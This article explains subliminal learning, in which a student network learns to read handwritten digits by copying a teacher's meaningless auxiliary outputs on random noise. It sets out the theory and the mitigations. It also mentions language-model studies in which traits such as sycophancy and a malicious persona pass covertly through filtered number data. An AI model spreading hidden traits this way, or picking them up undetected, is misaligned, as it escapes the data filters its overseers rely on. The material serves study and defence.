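# Can a neural network learn a skill by copying another network's meaningless outputs?

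## What is the digit experiment, and what did it show?

In the digit experiment, one neural network learns to read handwritten digits by copying another network's outputs. The copied outputs are spare ones with no assigned meaning, and the input images are random pixels. During training, the network never receives an image of a digit or a label. It then correctly identifies a little over half of real handwritten digits, where guessing would get one in ten. Alex Cloud and colleagues devised the experiment in 2025 as a proof of concept in a paper about language models, which *Nature* published in 2026. When Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues wrote *Learning Through Noise* in May 2026, they could name only one other group that had studied the setup, but several more have studied it since.

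### Networks, logits and distillation

The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, which a network takes in as 784 brightness values between 0 and 1, as 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* explains. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies those values by its own weights and adds up the products. It passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The second hidden layer does the same with the first layer's results. These layers are called hidden because their numbers are neither the input nor the answer. The final layer also computes weighted sums, but it doesn't replace negative ones with zero. These raw outputs are called logits. A network that reads digits has ten logits, one per digit, and its answer is the digit with the largest logit.

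A formula called softmax turns logits into probabilities. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$, the probability of digit $i$ is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

so that all ten come out positive and add up to one.

A new network has random weights, so its answers are worthless. Gradient descent improves the answers by adjusting the weights. The training program runs a batch of labelled images through the network and computes a loss, a number that is high when the answers are bad. (For digits, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right digit.) The program then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, shifts all the weights slightly that way, and moves on to the next batch. One pass through all the images is called an epoch.

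The target in this procedure can be another network's output instead of a human label. Training a student network to match a teacher network's outputs is called distillation. The name comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which aimed to compress large, expensive models into small ones. Its central observation was that a teacher's outputs carry much more information than labels do. A network that looks at a picture of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still a far larger one than it gives "carrot". One handwritten 2 might get a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, while another 2 might get the reverse. Both images have the label "2", but the teacher's outputs also show which 2s look like 3s.

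On the MNIST test set, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one that learned from labels alone made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's outputs, this extra information cut its errors to 74.

Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the images on which the student copied the teacher. The student missed 133 of the 1,010 3s in the test set, mostly because the constant that the network adds to its logit for "3" had ended up far too low. With that constant raised, the student missed only 14, getting 98.6% of the 3s right. This figure is slightly optimistic, because they tuned the increase on the test set itself. The student had seen no 3s in training and had learned about them only from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

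That student still had two large advantages, because it copied the outputs that represent digits and did so on real handwriting. Cloud and colleagues' design removes both advantages.

### The protocol

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, published a replication in April 2026 with an unusually large number of runs. Their version goes like this:

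1. Build a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units each, and 13 outputs. Ten of the outputs are class outputs, one for each digit. The other three are auxiliary outputs, which have no assigned meaning. Fill the network's roughly 270,000 weights with random values and make two identical copies, one to be the teacher and one to be the student. This is the shared start.
2. Train the teacher on 50,000 labelled MNIST images for five epochs. The loss depends on the ten class outputs only, so the auxiliary outputs can take any value at all without affecting it.
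3. Generate 60,000 noise inputs, images of the same size in which every pixel is an independent random number. Run them through the trained teacher and use only its three auxiliary logits.
4. Train the student, which still has its original random weights, to reproduce those three logits on the noise inputs, again for five epochs. The student's class outputs play no part in this loss.
5. Give the student the 10,000 real test digits and take its answers from the ten class outputs.

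The loss in the fourth step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities. Softmax turns the teacher's three auxiliary logits into probabilities $p_1, p_2, p_3$ and the student's into $q_1, q_2, q_3$, and the quantity to minimise is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{3} p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

which is zero exactly when the two sets agree. Three probabilities that add up to one contain only two independent numbers, so two numbers per noise image is all that the student ever gets from the teacher. At a batch size of 1,024, the whole of its training comes to fewer than 300 weight updates.

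Each network has a body, meaning its hidden layers, and two output heads, which are sets of weights that turn the activity of the last hidden layer into outputs. One head produces the class outputs and the other produces the auxiliary outputs. Training the teacher adjusts its class head, but training the student leaves its class head unchanged. The last step is therefore the oddest part of the experiment, because the student classifies a real 7 using 2,560 weights that still have their random values from the first step. Anything the student has learned must be in its body.

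### The result

Kitkana and Arora ran the experiment with 100 random seeds, each of which fixes the random draws for one run. The students averaged 55.28% accuracy on real digits, with a standard deviation of 10.48 percentage points. The worst student scored 26.31% and the best 76.04%.

Guessing would score about 10%, and on 10,000 test images luck would shift that by only a fraction of a percentage point. All hundred students, even the worst, scored far above that, so the effect is real. But its size varied widely. The same training procedure produced one student that read a quarter of the digits correctly and another that read three quarters, so a single run, or a handful, is weak evidence of how strong the effect is.

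In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested whether a random network already sorts digits a little and whether any training on noise helps, since either could explain why the student's class outputs do better than chance. They used a smaller network, with one hidden layer of 100 units and 20 auxiliary outputs, which they call "ghost outputs". The teacher scored 96.4% and the student 75.16%. The same network scored 8.37% before any distillation, so the untrained class outputs could not already classify digits. A student that went through the full procedure with a teacher that had begun from different random weights scored only 9.52%, so training on noise was not enough by itself. In this setup, the student needs a teacher that has learned digits and that began from the same random weights as the student.

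Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, used a wider network, with 512 units in each of two hidden layers and three auxiliary outputs. Over five seeds, their teachers averaged 94.3% and their students 54.3%, almost the same as Kitkana and Arora's figure. The close match is partly luck, since the unmodified student averages 42.3% and 64.3% in two other experiments in the same paper. Chauhan and Shah attribute the differences to separate pools of seeds, but that explanation is doubtful because the standard deviation within each pool was under six points. The hundred-seed average is the safer figure. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) also reproduced the effect in an appendix to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, a paper about language models, and left its explanation to future work.

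The student's 55% accuracy is interesting because guessing among ten digits would get about 10%. It is still too low for a useful digit reader. Hinton and colleagues' small network, trained on plain labels, got over 98%. Students do much better with more auxiliary outputs, but nobody proposes the procedure as a way to train networks.

### In what sense are the outputs meaningless?

The auxiliary outputs are meaningless as training targets, because none of them stands for a digit or anything else, and the teacher's training never favoured one value for them over another. They still contain meaningful information, though, and much of the apparent paradox comes from confusing what the outputs stand for with the information they contain.

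Let $g(x)$ be the activity of the last hidden layer when the network receives image $x$. Leaving out constants, the class outputs are $W_C\,g(x)$ and the auxiliary outputs are $W_A\,g(x)$, where $W_C$ and $W_A$ are the weights of the two heads. Training the teacher on digits changes $W_C$ and the body, which computes $g$, but not $W_A$. Chauhan and Shah checked this and found that the auxiliary weights had moved by less than $10^{-15}$, which is effectively zero. The auxiliary outputs still change because $g$ does. Each of them is a fixed random mixture of the hidden activities, and after training those activities differ systematically between a 4 and a 9, so the auxiliary outputs do too.

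Chauhan and Shah used 10,000 test images to estimate how much information about the digit survives in the teacher's three auxiliary logits, which are random mixtures. Identifying one of ten equally likely digits takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, and the three logits carried about 1.89 bits. Even with the best possible decoding rule, someone who had only those three numbers could identify at most about 78.5% of the digits. The estimate is rough (Chauhan and Shah allow for an error of 10 to 20%), and some of the information would be there before any training, since even a random network gives different outputs for different images. Still, by this estimate the auxiliary logits carry more than half of the information needed to identify the digit, so they are not meaningless.

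That measurement used real digits as inputs, but the student only gets the teacher's auxiliary outputs on noise, where there is no digit for them to be informative about. Those outputs instead carry information about how the teacher's body responds to arbitrary input after learning to classify digits. To reproduce those responses, the student has to change its own body. Because it began from the same weights as the teacher, the changes that work on noise also tend to move it towards a body that can classify digits. Li and colleagues' mismatched student also had a competent teacher with informative outputs, but it stayed at chance.

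### Owls, and the question about skills and facts

Cloud and colleagues built the digit experiment as a small version of an effect they had found in language models. In this effect, which they named subliminal learning, a student acquires a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait. In the best-known case, the teacher is a language model instructed to love owls. Researchers have it continue lists of numbers, throw out any reply that contains anything else, and train a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy then tends to name the owl as its favourite animal. Li and colleagues repeated this with cats, and the share of "cat" answers rose from 3.1% to 91.1%, while a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction stayed at 2.9%. A shared starting point matters in language models too, though less absolutely than early results suggested.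 In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that preferences can pass through numbers between small models with different starting weights and differently ordered training data, but far more weakly. Among students that beat every control, the median rise in the probability of the target animal was 0.8 percentage points for such pairs, compared with 35.3 for copies of one model.

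In experiments with language models, a critic can always suspect that the filter missed something. In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that references to the teacher's traits had survived in the training data. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers can't tell better than chance which of them go with which trait. The digit experiment avoids this argument because independent random pixels contain no hidden references to handwriting.

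The digit experiment also differs from the owl case in what the student acquires. A fondness for owls is a disposition, a tendency to use existing abilities in a certain way. The student could already talk about owls, and a one-line instruction would have produced the same behaviour without any training. Reading digits is a skill, a general rule that works on new cases. The test images are new to both the teacher and the student, so a memorised list of answers would not help. A fact, as the term is used here, is an arbitrary association that cannot be worked out from other cases. A password is a fact in this sense, because knowing a thousand other people's passwords does not help anyone find a missing one.

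Until recently, nearly all the evidence from language models was about dispositions. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) list what earlier work had passed from teacher to student: favourite animals, a habit of replying in a particular language, sycophancy, and a malicious persona. They point out that any of these can also be produced by a prompt or a steering vector (one fixed direction added to a model's internal activity). This evidence could suggest that only dispositions, not skills or facts, can pass through unrelated data.

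The digit experiment appears to be a counterexample, and an old one, since it was published alongside the owl experiment. Whether it refutes the claim is a separate question from how far it applies to the facts that language models hold. The digit test measures how well a student handles new images, and nothing in it is arbitrary in the way a password is. The conditions were also favorable. The student started from the same random weights the teacher had started from, it copied exact output values while the owl student copied only sampled text, and the teacher had learned just one thing.

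## Why does copying meaningless outputs teach a network to read digits?

If teacher and student start with the same weights, a small first step of gradient descent towards the teacher's outputs never moves the student's weights against the direction in which the teacher's weights moved. Cloud and colleagues proved this in the paper that introduced the experiment, and most later explanations start from it. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) restates the result as two cases, with the student's step going either towards the teacher or at a right angle to the teacher's movement.

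The proof covers a single small training step. Kitkana and Arora's students took almost 300 steps and copied teachers that had taken about 245, so the proof alone can't explain why the students read more than half of the test digits. It does explain why they started in the right direction.

### One small step

Let $\theta$ be the list of all of a network's weights. Both networks start at $\theta_0$, and training moves the teacher's weights by $\Delta\theta_T$. For a given noise image, let $A$ be the table of how fast each auxiliary output changes as each weight changes. If $\Delta\theta_T$ is small, the teacher's auxiliary outputs on that image change by $A\,\Delta\theta_T$ to first order, which means ignoring effects that shrink with the square of the movement.

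The student is still at $\theta_0$, so $A\,\Delta\theta_T$ is also the gap between the teacher's auxiliary outputs and its own. Brockers and colleagues work through the case of a squared-error loss, where one gradient step of size $\eta$ moves the student's weights by

$$\Delta\theta_S = \eta\, A^\top A\,\Delta\theta_T$$

Reading from the right, $A$ converts the teacher's movement into a gap between outputs, and $A^\top$ (the same table with rows and columns swapped) converts the gap back into a movement of weights. To compare the two movements, multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. This inner product is positive when the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, and here it comes to

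$$\Delta\theta_T \cdot \Delta\theta_S = \eta\,\lVert A\,\Delta\theta_T \rVert^2$$

A squared length can't be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's training did not change its auxiliary outputs on that noise image. Brockers and colleagues argue that this almost never happens with random noise.

The derivation does not depend on the teacher reading digits correctly. Madl trained teachers on scrambled labels, so that each digit had the wrong name, and the students used those wrong names more often than chance would predict.

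The square appears only because the same table $A$ does both conversions, which requires the two networks to have the same weights when the student takes its step. The step also has to be plain gradient descent. Kitkana and Arora used Adam, a popular method that rescales the step for each weight separately. This can in principle tilt a step past 90 degrees. But Blank and colleagues also got the effect with plain stochastic gradient descent, so it doesn't depend on Adam.

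The result's implications for digits depend on how the teacher trained. If the teacher took one small gradient step on the digit loss, it moved in the direction that lowers that loss fastest, and a student that doesn't move against that direction can't increase its own digit loss, to first order. After five epochs, however, the teacher's total movement is the straight line from its first weights to its last, and a short step along that line might not lower the loss. Madl also notes that the theorem establishes whether transfer can happen, but not how much.

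### An example to check by hand

Take a network with two pixels and two hidden units. Its hidden activity is $Wx$, where $x$ is the image and $W$ is a 2-by-2 grid of weights, and for simplicity negative sums stay negative. The class head $w_z$ produces one class output, $w_z \cdot Wx$. The auxiliary head $w_h$ produces one auxiliary output, $w_h \cdot Wx$. Both heads stay fixed, and only $W$ changes. Let

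$$w_z = (1,1), \quad w_h = (1,0), \quad x_o = (1,0), \quad x_u = (1,1)$$

where $x_o$ is the digit and $x_u$ is the noise image.

Suppose that the teacher's class output on the digit is too low. The change to $W$ that raises it fastest is the grid $w_z x_o^\top$, in which the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the $i$-th number of $w_z$ times the $j$-th number of $x_o$. A teacher step of 0.1 therefore adds

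$$0.1\, w_z x_o^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the class output on the digit rises by 0.2. The auxiliary output on the noise image rises too, by $0.1 \times (w_z \cdot w_h)(x_o \cdot x_u) = 0.1$, although nothing in the teacher's training asked for that.

The student has the original $W$, so its auxiliary output on the noise image is now 0.1 below the teacher's. A step of size 0.5, which happens to close the gap exactly, adds

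$$0.5 \times 0.1\, w_h x_u^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.05 & 0.05 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now show the student the digit. Its class output has gone up by 0.05, a quarter of the teacher's gain, although the student trained only on the noise image. For any choice of heads and images, with step sizes $\eta_T$ and $\eta_S$, the student's class output on the digit changes by

$$\eta_S\,\eta_T\,(w_z \cdot w_h)^2\,(x_u \cdot x_o)^2$$

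Each overlap comes in twice. When the teacher learns, $w_z \cdot w_h$ and $x_u \cdot x_o$ determine how much of its learning about the digit shows up in the auxiliary output on noise. When the student corrects that output, the same two numbers determine how much the correction changes its class output on the digit. If an overlap is negative, it is negative both times and the signs cancel. (Had the teacher needed to lower its class output, the whole expression would change sign and the student's output would fall as well.)

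The student's change differs from the teacher's. The teacher altered how both hidden units respond to the first pixel, while the student altered how the first hidden unit responds to both pixels. Only one of the four weights changed in both networks, and the angle between the two changes is 60 degrees. As a side effect, the student's class output on the image $(0,1)$ rose by 0.05, while the teacher's stayed the same.

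With $w_h = (1,-1)$, the student learns nothing from the teacher. The teacher's step raises both hidden activities by the same amount, and this auxiliary output is the difference between them, so it doesn't change ($w_z \cdot w_h = 1 - 1 = 0$). The student's output already matches the teacher's, so its weights don't change either. A noise image of $(0,1)$ would have the same result, because it has no pixel in common with the digit.

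If the two networks have different heads, the squares disappear and the guarantee goes with them. Write $w_z'$ and $w_h'$ for the student's heads. The part of its change that comes from the teacher's learning is now

$$\eta_S\,\eta_T\,(w_z \cdot w_h)(w_z' \cdot w_h')(x_u \cdot x_o)^2$$

and a product of two different numbers can have either sign. Give the student the auxiliary head $(-1,0)$, keep the class heads equal, and start both networks from a $W$ of zeros. The student can still match the teacher's auxiliary output on the noise image perfectly, but its class output on the digit falls by 0.05. With any other starting $W$ there is a further nuisance, since different heads give different outputs even before the teacher has learned anything, and the student spends part of its step closing that irrelevant gap. Brockers and colleagues prove the general version: with mismatched auxiliary heads,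 the matrix that links the two movements is no longer symmetric, and a large enough mismatch can turn the student away from the teacher.

### The full-sized network

A real digit network has ten class outputs, several auxiliary outputs and a body that is not linear. Li and colleagues derived the corresponding formula for it. Keep $W_C$ and $W_A$ for the weights of the two heads, of which $w_z$ and $w_h$ were one-output versions. After one teacher step on the digit and one student step on the noise image, the student's ten class outputs on the digit change by approximately

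$$-\eta_S\,\eta_T\; W_C\, K\, W_A^\top\; W_A\, K^\top\, W_C^\top\; \nabla \ell$$

The expression is easiest to read from right to left:

- $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient of the teacher's loss on the digit. With the minus sign in front, it gives the class outputs that ought to rise and the ones that ought to fall.
- $W_C^\top$ translates this into changes in the activity of the last hidden layer.
- $K^\top$ carries those changes from the digit to the noise image. The matrix $K$, called the feature kernel, measures how far a weight change that alters the hidden activity on one of the images also alters it on the other.
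- $W_A$ reads the altered activity out as auxiliary outputs, which the student then copies.
- $W_A^\top$, $K$ and $W_C$ make the same translations in reverse, from the auxiliary outputs on noise to the class outputs on the digit.

Li and colleagues call the whole product a chained cross-task kernel. If $M = W_C K W_A^\top$, the product equals $M M^\top$, a matrix times its own transpose, which is the many-output version of a square. In the two-pixel network, $K$ is the number $x_o \cdot x_u$ times the identity matrix, and the formula reduces to the squares above.

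The student's loss on that digit therefore changes by $-\eta_S \eta_T \lVert M^\top \nabla \ell \rVert^2$, which is never positive. Li and colleagues describe this as a guarantee that the student aligns with the teacher's task. The guarantee holds for one step and one digit, but it covers only the loss. Individual class outputs can still move the wrong way, and the correct digit may not end up with the largest output.

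The two heads share no weights, so the formula contains only sensitivities of the body. Li and colleagues tested this by freezing parts of the student. When they froze both heads and trained only the body, the student reached 73.11%, close to the ordinary student's 75.16%. When they froze the body, the student stayed at its starting 8.37%. The first result is the informative one, because a student with a frozen body and an untouched class head always gives the same answers.

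Blank and colleagues also let the student adjust only its biases, the constants that each unit adds to its weighted sum, and accuracy stayed near 10%. A bias contributes the same amount for every image, much like the steering vector they use to explain subliminal learning in language models, so a constant shift doesn't account for the digit result. The student has to change the weights that determine how its hidden units respond to different pixels, as $w_h x_u^\top$ did in the small example.

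### Why an untrained class head can read the new body

Training changes the teacher's class head but not the student's. If it had turned the teacher's head weights far from their initial direction, the student could copy the teacher's hidden layers perfectly and still misclassify digits, because its own head would not match those layers.

Brockers and colleagues show how bad that could get. Imagine drawing the student's class head afresh at random. Its ten rows are as likely to come in one order as in any other, so for each image the correct label lands on the highest-scoring row one time in ten. Average accuracy is therefore exactly 10%, however good the body is. (A single student can get lucky. If its body separates the digits cleanly, a random head amounts to a shuffle of the labels, and a shuffle that leaves two of the ten in place scores about 20%.)

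They argue that the teacher's class head barely changes direction because the body learns first. At the start of training, the hidden activities for the ten digits form a shapeless cloud. No direction in it separates 4s from 9s, so the head gets only a weak signal about where to turn. The body gets a clear signal from the first batch to push each image's activity along the head's row of weights for its digit and away from the other nine rows. The digits therefore separate along the rows' existing directions, and from then on the gradient mostly lengthens each row and hardly rotates it.

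This is a sketch of typical behaviour, not a theorem. It relies on the ten rows being nearly at right angles to one another, as random rows are when the hidden layer has many more units than there are digits. The layer here has 256 units for ten digits, so the condition holds easily, and the student's original class head can still use what the teacher's body learned.

### Hundreds of steps

Once the networks take many steps, the sensitivities in $A$ and $K$ change as the weights change. The student's sensitivities then differ from those that shaped the teacher's movement, so the matrix is no longer an exact square. The teacher has also learned from thousands of images, so the student's correction on one noise image mixes what the teacher learned from all of them.

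Li and colleagues split the student's change on a digit into three parts. The first, self-influence, comes from the teacher's steps on that same digit, calculated with the student's current sensitivities, and it keeps the form $M M^\top$ at every step. The second, drift, is the error from using those current sensitivities in place of the ones the teacher had at the time. The third, interference, comes from the teacher's steps on other images. They argue that drift and interference are noise that averages out over many steps, while self-influence keeps adding up.

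The split is correct algebra if the teacher's outputs are close to linear in the weights between the student's weights and the teacher's. The rest of the argument relies on assumptions. Li and colleagues take from the theory of very wide networks that sensitivities drift slowly, and they assert without proof that drift and interference average to zero. A smaller gap is that $M M^\top$ multiplies the loss gradient from some point in the teacher's training. Because the matrix is positive in the matrix sense, the result is guaranteed to agree with that gradient, but not with the student's own gradient, which may by then differ.

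A more serious problem is that accuracy is measured on test digits, which the teacher never trained on. These digits have no self-influence part, so everything the student gets right on the test set must come from the part labelled interference. Interference therefore can't average to zero.

The two-pixel network suggests a repair. Let the teacher train on many images. Each step adds some multiple of $w_z x_t^\top$ to $W$, where $x_t$ is the image for that step, so the total is $w_z s^\top$, with $s$ a weighted sum of the training images. On any image $x$, the teacher's class output changes by

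$$\lVert w_z \rVert^2\,(s \cdot x)$$

Now average the student's first step over a large number of noise images whose pixels are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Its class output on the same image changes by

$$\eta_S\,\sigma^2\,(w_z \cdot w_h)^2\,(s \cdot x)$$

Both expressions contain $s \cdot x$, and the other factors don't depend on the image, so the student's change is the same fraction of the teacher's change on every image, including images that neither network has trained on. For a single noise image, the cross term between a test digit and a training digit can have either sign. Averaged over noise, it becomes proportional to the overlap between the two digits, which is large when they look alike. What the teacher learned from other 7s therefore helps the student with a new 7. Noise works as a probe without resembling handwriting because it has no preferred direction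 in pixel space.

This calculation assumes a linear body, so it proves nothing about a real one, which is not linear. But Madl's measurements suggest that the linear picture is still a good guide for networks this small. Before training any student, Madl computed the cosine between the student's first update and the teacher's total movement. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.) Across 54 kinds of noise, ranking the students by this cosine gave almost the same order as ranking them by final accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. Madl then fixed the prediction rule and applied it to five new kinds of noise before training students on them, and the predictions were off by 5.9 percentage points on average. Madl had expected noise made only of fine detail to transfer little, but the rule predicted 81.5% accuracy and the student scored 82.5%.

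That is strong evidence that the first step sets the direction of the later ones. The linear approximation is most accurate for briefly trained teachers. As the teacher's weights moved further from their starting values, the cosine between the student's actual first update and the predicted one fell from 0.98 to 0.87.

### How much of the teacher's body gets through?

The inner pair of factors in the kernel, $W_A^\top W_A$, keeps only the changes in hidden activity that lie along the rows of the auxiliary head. Brockers and colleagues treat it as a random projection of the hidden layer onto as many dimensions as there are auxiliary outputs. Even with a single output, the student's first step points in the right direction, and with more outputs, the student recovers more of the teacher's movement.

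Go back to the two-pixel example and let the student train until it matches the teacher's auxiliary output on every possible image. Its total change settles at

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The side effect on the second pixel is gone, and the class output on the digit has risen by 0.1, half of the teacher's gain. The student has recovered everything the teacher learned in its first hidden unit and nothing from its second, because $w_h = (1,0)$ gives the second unit zero weight. Another auxiliary output with the head $(0,1)$ would recover the rest.

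One informal account of the digit experiment extends this to the real network. It suggests that the student learns about one new hidden direction per auxiliary output, so copying three outputs would give it roughly three directions that its random starting weights lacked. The class head could partly decode these directions because it started with the same weights as the teacher's class head. The account's author calls it a rough mental model that may contain errors. The supporting evidence is a plot of the principal components of the last hidden layer (its main directions, ranked by how much of the variation each explains). The number of components that stood clearly above those of the untrained network roughly matched the number of auxiliary outputs the student had copied.

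The picture fits the modest accuracies, because three directions have to represent ten digits and some digits must overlap. It also fits, more loosely, an experiment by Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They limited the rank of the student's weight changes, which is the number of independent directions in which each layer's weights can move. Transfer grew with the rank, peaked somewhere between 8 and 64, and then weakened. When they trained networks directly on digit labels, accuracy stopped improving at ranks of 8 to 16, so learning to read these digits takes only a handful of directions per layer. Feng and colleagues interpret this to mean that transfer needs enough capacity for the task but weakens with any surplus. The experiment doesn't test the one-direction-per-output rule, because it varied the rank of the weight changes and not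 the number of outputs the student copied.

### Removing the useful part of each step

If this explanation is right, a small agreement between copying and digit reading should persist throughout the student's training, and removing it should remove the skill. Kitkana and Arora tested both predictions in the hundred-seed experiment.

At each step of the student's training, they computed two gradients. The copying gradient came from the noise images, and the student trained on it. The digit gradient came from 10,000 labelled digits that they had set aside, and it showed which way the weights would have to move to improve digit reading. In the monitoring runs, they measured the digit gradient but didn't train on it.

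The two gradients had a positive inner product on 78.1% of steps, but their average cosine was only 0.00752, or an angle of about 89.6 degrees. Two random directions among 270,000 weights would typically have a cosine of around 0.002, positive or negative, though this is only a rough yardstick because gradients aren't random directions. The alignment was highest early in training, when the student's digit loss also fell fastest. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern over 1,500 steps of their smaller network. The student's class outputs kept moving noisily in the right direction, while a student with a different start showed almost no such tendency.

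A cosine of 0.0075 looks too small to teach anyone anything. So Kitkana and Arora intervened. Whenever the copying gradient $g$ had a positive inner product with the digit gradient $t$, they replaced it with

$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g \cdot t}{\lVert t \rVert^2}\, t$$

This subtracts the part of $g$ that lies along $t$ and leaves the part at right angles to it. Average accuracy dropped from 55.28% to 10.14%, which is chance, but the curves of the copying loss looked the same with and without the intervention.

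The projection hardly slows the copying because the gradients are nearly perpendicular. To first order, the projected step reduces the copying loss by $\sin^2\phi$ times as much as the full step, where $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients. At the average cosine, this factor is about 0.99994. Although the student loses all of its skill at digits, its progress in copying falls by less than a hundredth of a percent.

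A student can therefore match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on noise just as well without learning to read digits, so good copying is not evidence of transfer. Madl likewise found that how much a student reduced its copying loss did not predict its accuracy on digits. Transfer depends on the path gradient descent takes from the shared starting point. Nearly all of each step fits the noise in ways irrelevant to handwriting, but a small part changes how the student reads digits, mostly in the same direction from step to step.

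The projection removed the helpful part of a step when the gradients agreed but left the harmful part when they disagreed, so the result is slightly less clean than it looks. Those uncorrected steps may partly explain why the student's digit loss rose markedly under the intervention instead of just levelling off. Removing both parts would isolate the effect better. Even so, the drop to chance shows that first-order agreement drives the transfer here, and that higher-order effects can't produce the skill without it. Kitkana and Arora caution that this may not hold in other settings.

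### Why liminal training fails here

The same experiment gave poor marks to a remedy called liminal training, which its inventors designed for language models. It adds a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and the penalty is strongest at the beginning:

$$\text{loss} = \text{copying loss} + \lambda(t)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{starting outputs} \,\Vert\, \text{current outputs})$$

The weight $\lambda(t)$ stays constant for the first epoch and then declines linearly to zero. This schedule is meant to restrain the student while it would otherwise absorb the teacher's traits, then let it learn the intended task.

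Liminal training works fairly well in language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) trained students on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal. Ordinary training raised the probability of that animal by 3.0 percentage points on average, and liminal training raised it by 0.2. When the data were worked solutions to school maths problems, liminal training reduced the rise from 3.32 points to 0.85, while the students kept nearly all of their improvement at maths (22.2 points, against 23.0 with ordinary training). Applying the penalty only in the first epoch worked about as well as the full schedule, but applying it late worked less well.

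Kitkana and Arora applied the same schedule to the auxiliary outputs of the digit student, and accuracy fell from 55.28% to 48.97%. The penalty reduced the alignment between the gradients during the first epoch and slowed the student's learning, but the student sped up again as the penalty faded and made up most of the difference.

The two-pixel network suggests why. An equal penalty for leaving the starting output makes its student settle about halfway between that output and the teacher's. The student still moves in the same direction, only less far, and it covers the remaining distance when the penalty is removed. In the digit experiment, the penalty and the copying loss act on the same three outputs, and the student has no separate task to learn once the penalty is removed. The maths students did have a separate task, and that difference may explain the contrast, although neither paper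 tests it.

Some ways of keeping a student near its start can increase transfer in language models. Feng and colleagues found that transfer grew when they restricted or penalised changes to the weights, whereas Yanagisawa and colleagues had penalised changes to the outputs. After training on the same number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student whose weights were all free to change named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student restricted to changes of rank one. Feng and colleagues tentatively suggest that a preference for cats is a simple change to the model, and that restrictions favour simple changes.

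Of the two interventions on the digit student, only the projection stopped the transfer. It needs the digit gradient, so anyone using it has to know in advance which trait to block and have labelled examples of that trait.

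## What decides how much skill passes, and when does it fail?

Students trained only on noise have correctly identified anywhere from 10% of real digits, which is chance, to 96.8%, which matches their teachers' accuracy. The number of auxiliary outputs and the amount of noise explain part of that range. The rest depends mostly on whether the student's output heads fit the teacher's and how far the teacher's weights moved during training.

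### More outputs and more noise

Brockers and colleagues varied both quantities in a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, the same size as Kitkana and Arora's. They averaged each result over 20 seeds. Their baseline student copied ten auxiliary outputs on 60,000 noise inputs per epoch, for five epochs. When the student and teacher started from the same weights, the student's accuracy rose with the number of auxiliary outputs and came close to the teacher's.

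They trained the student with squared error instead of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which matters when there are few outputs. With KL, the student matches probabilities, which give it one fewer number per image than there are outputs, so it learns nothing from a single auxiliary output. Squared error compares the logits themselves. When Madl ran the digit experiment with both losses, students reached 66% with squared error and 54% with KL.

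With squared error, one auxiliary output is enough for a fairly good student. Brockers and colleagues kept the number of outputs at one and increased the number of noise inputs. Average accuracy rose to a peak of about 83%, then declined as they added more. They conclude that extra noise can't fully make up for having only one output, but this doesn't explain why accuracy fell instead of levelling off.

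That peak is hard to square with the informal account in which a student learns about one new hidden direction per auxiliary output, since one direction could hardly separate ten digits. The account suits a linear body, like the one in the two-pixel example. Real hidden units switch off when their weighted sum is negative, and this makes a single output much more revealing. In a network with one hidden layer, leaving out constants, an auxiliary output is

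$$h(x) = \sum_k a_k \max(0,\; u_k \cdot x)$$

where $u_k$ holds the weights of hidden unit $k$ and $a_k$ is that unit's weight in the auxiliary head. At the point where unit $k$ switches on, the slope of $h$ jumps by $a_k u_k$. Someone who could feed in any image they liked could find these kinks one by one and read off every hidden unit's weights, up to a scale factor, from the one output. Gradient descent on random noise does nothing so deliberate. But the information is there, and each extra noise image narrows down the hidden weights that could have produced the teacher's outputs.

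Extra outputs do little to make up for a shortage of noise inputs. With 1,000 noise inputs per epoch, accuracy stopped at about 29% however many auxiliary outputs Brockers and colleagues added. They attribute this to noisy gradients, but the student may simply have trained too little. If they kept their usual batch size of 1,000, it made only five weight updates, one per epoch, compared with 300 in the baseline. The sweep doesn't separate the effect of more noise from that of longer training.

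Li and colleagues found that, in a network of 100 hidden units, accuracy rose steeply over the first few auxiliary outputs and levelled off somewhere between five and ten, with either loss. Even the students with the most auxiliary outputs stayed at about 83%, while the teacher scored about 96%. Li and colleagues infer that classifying these digits requires only a few directions in the hidden layer. They attribute the remaining gap to drift and interference during training, and call it inevitable.

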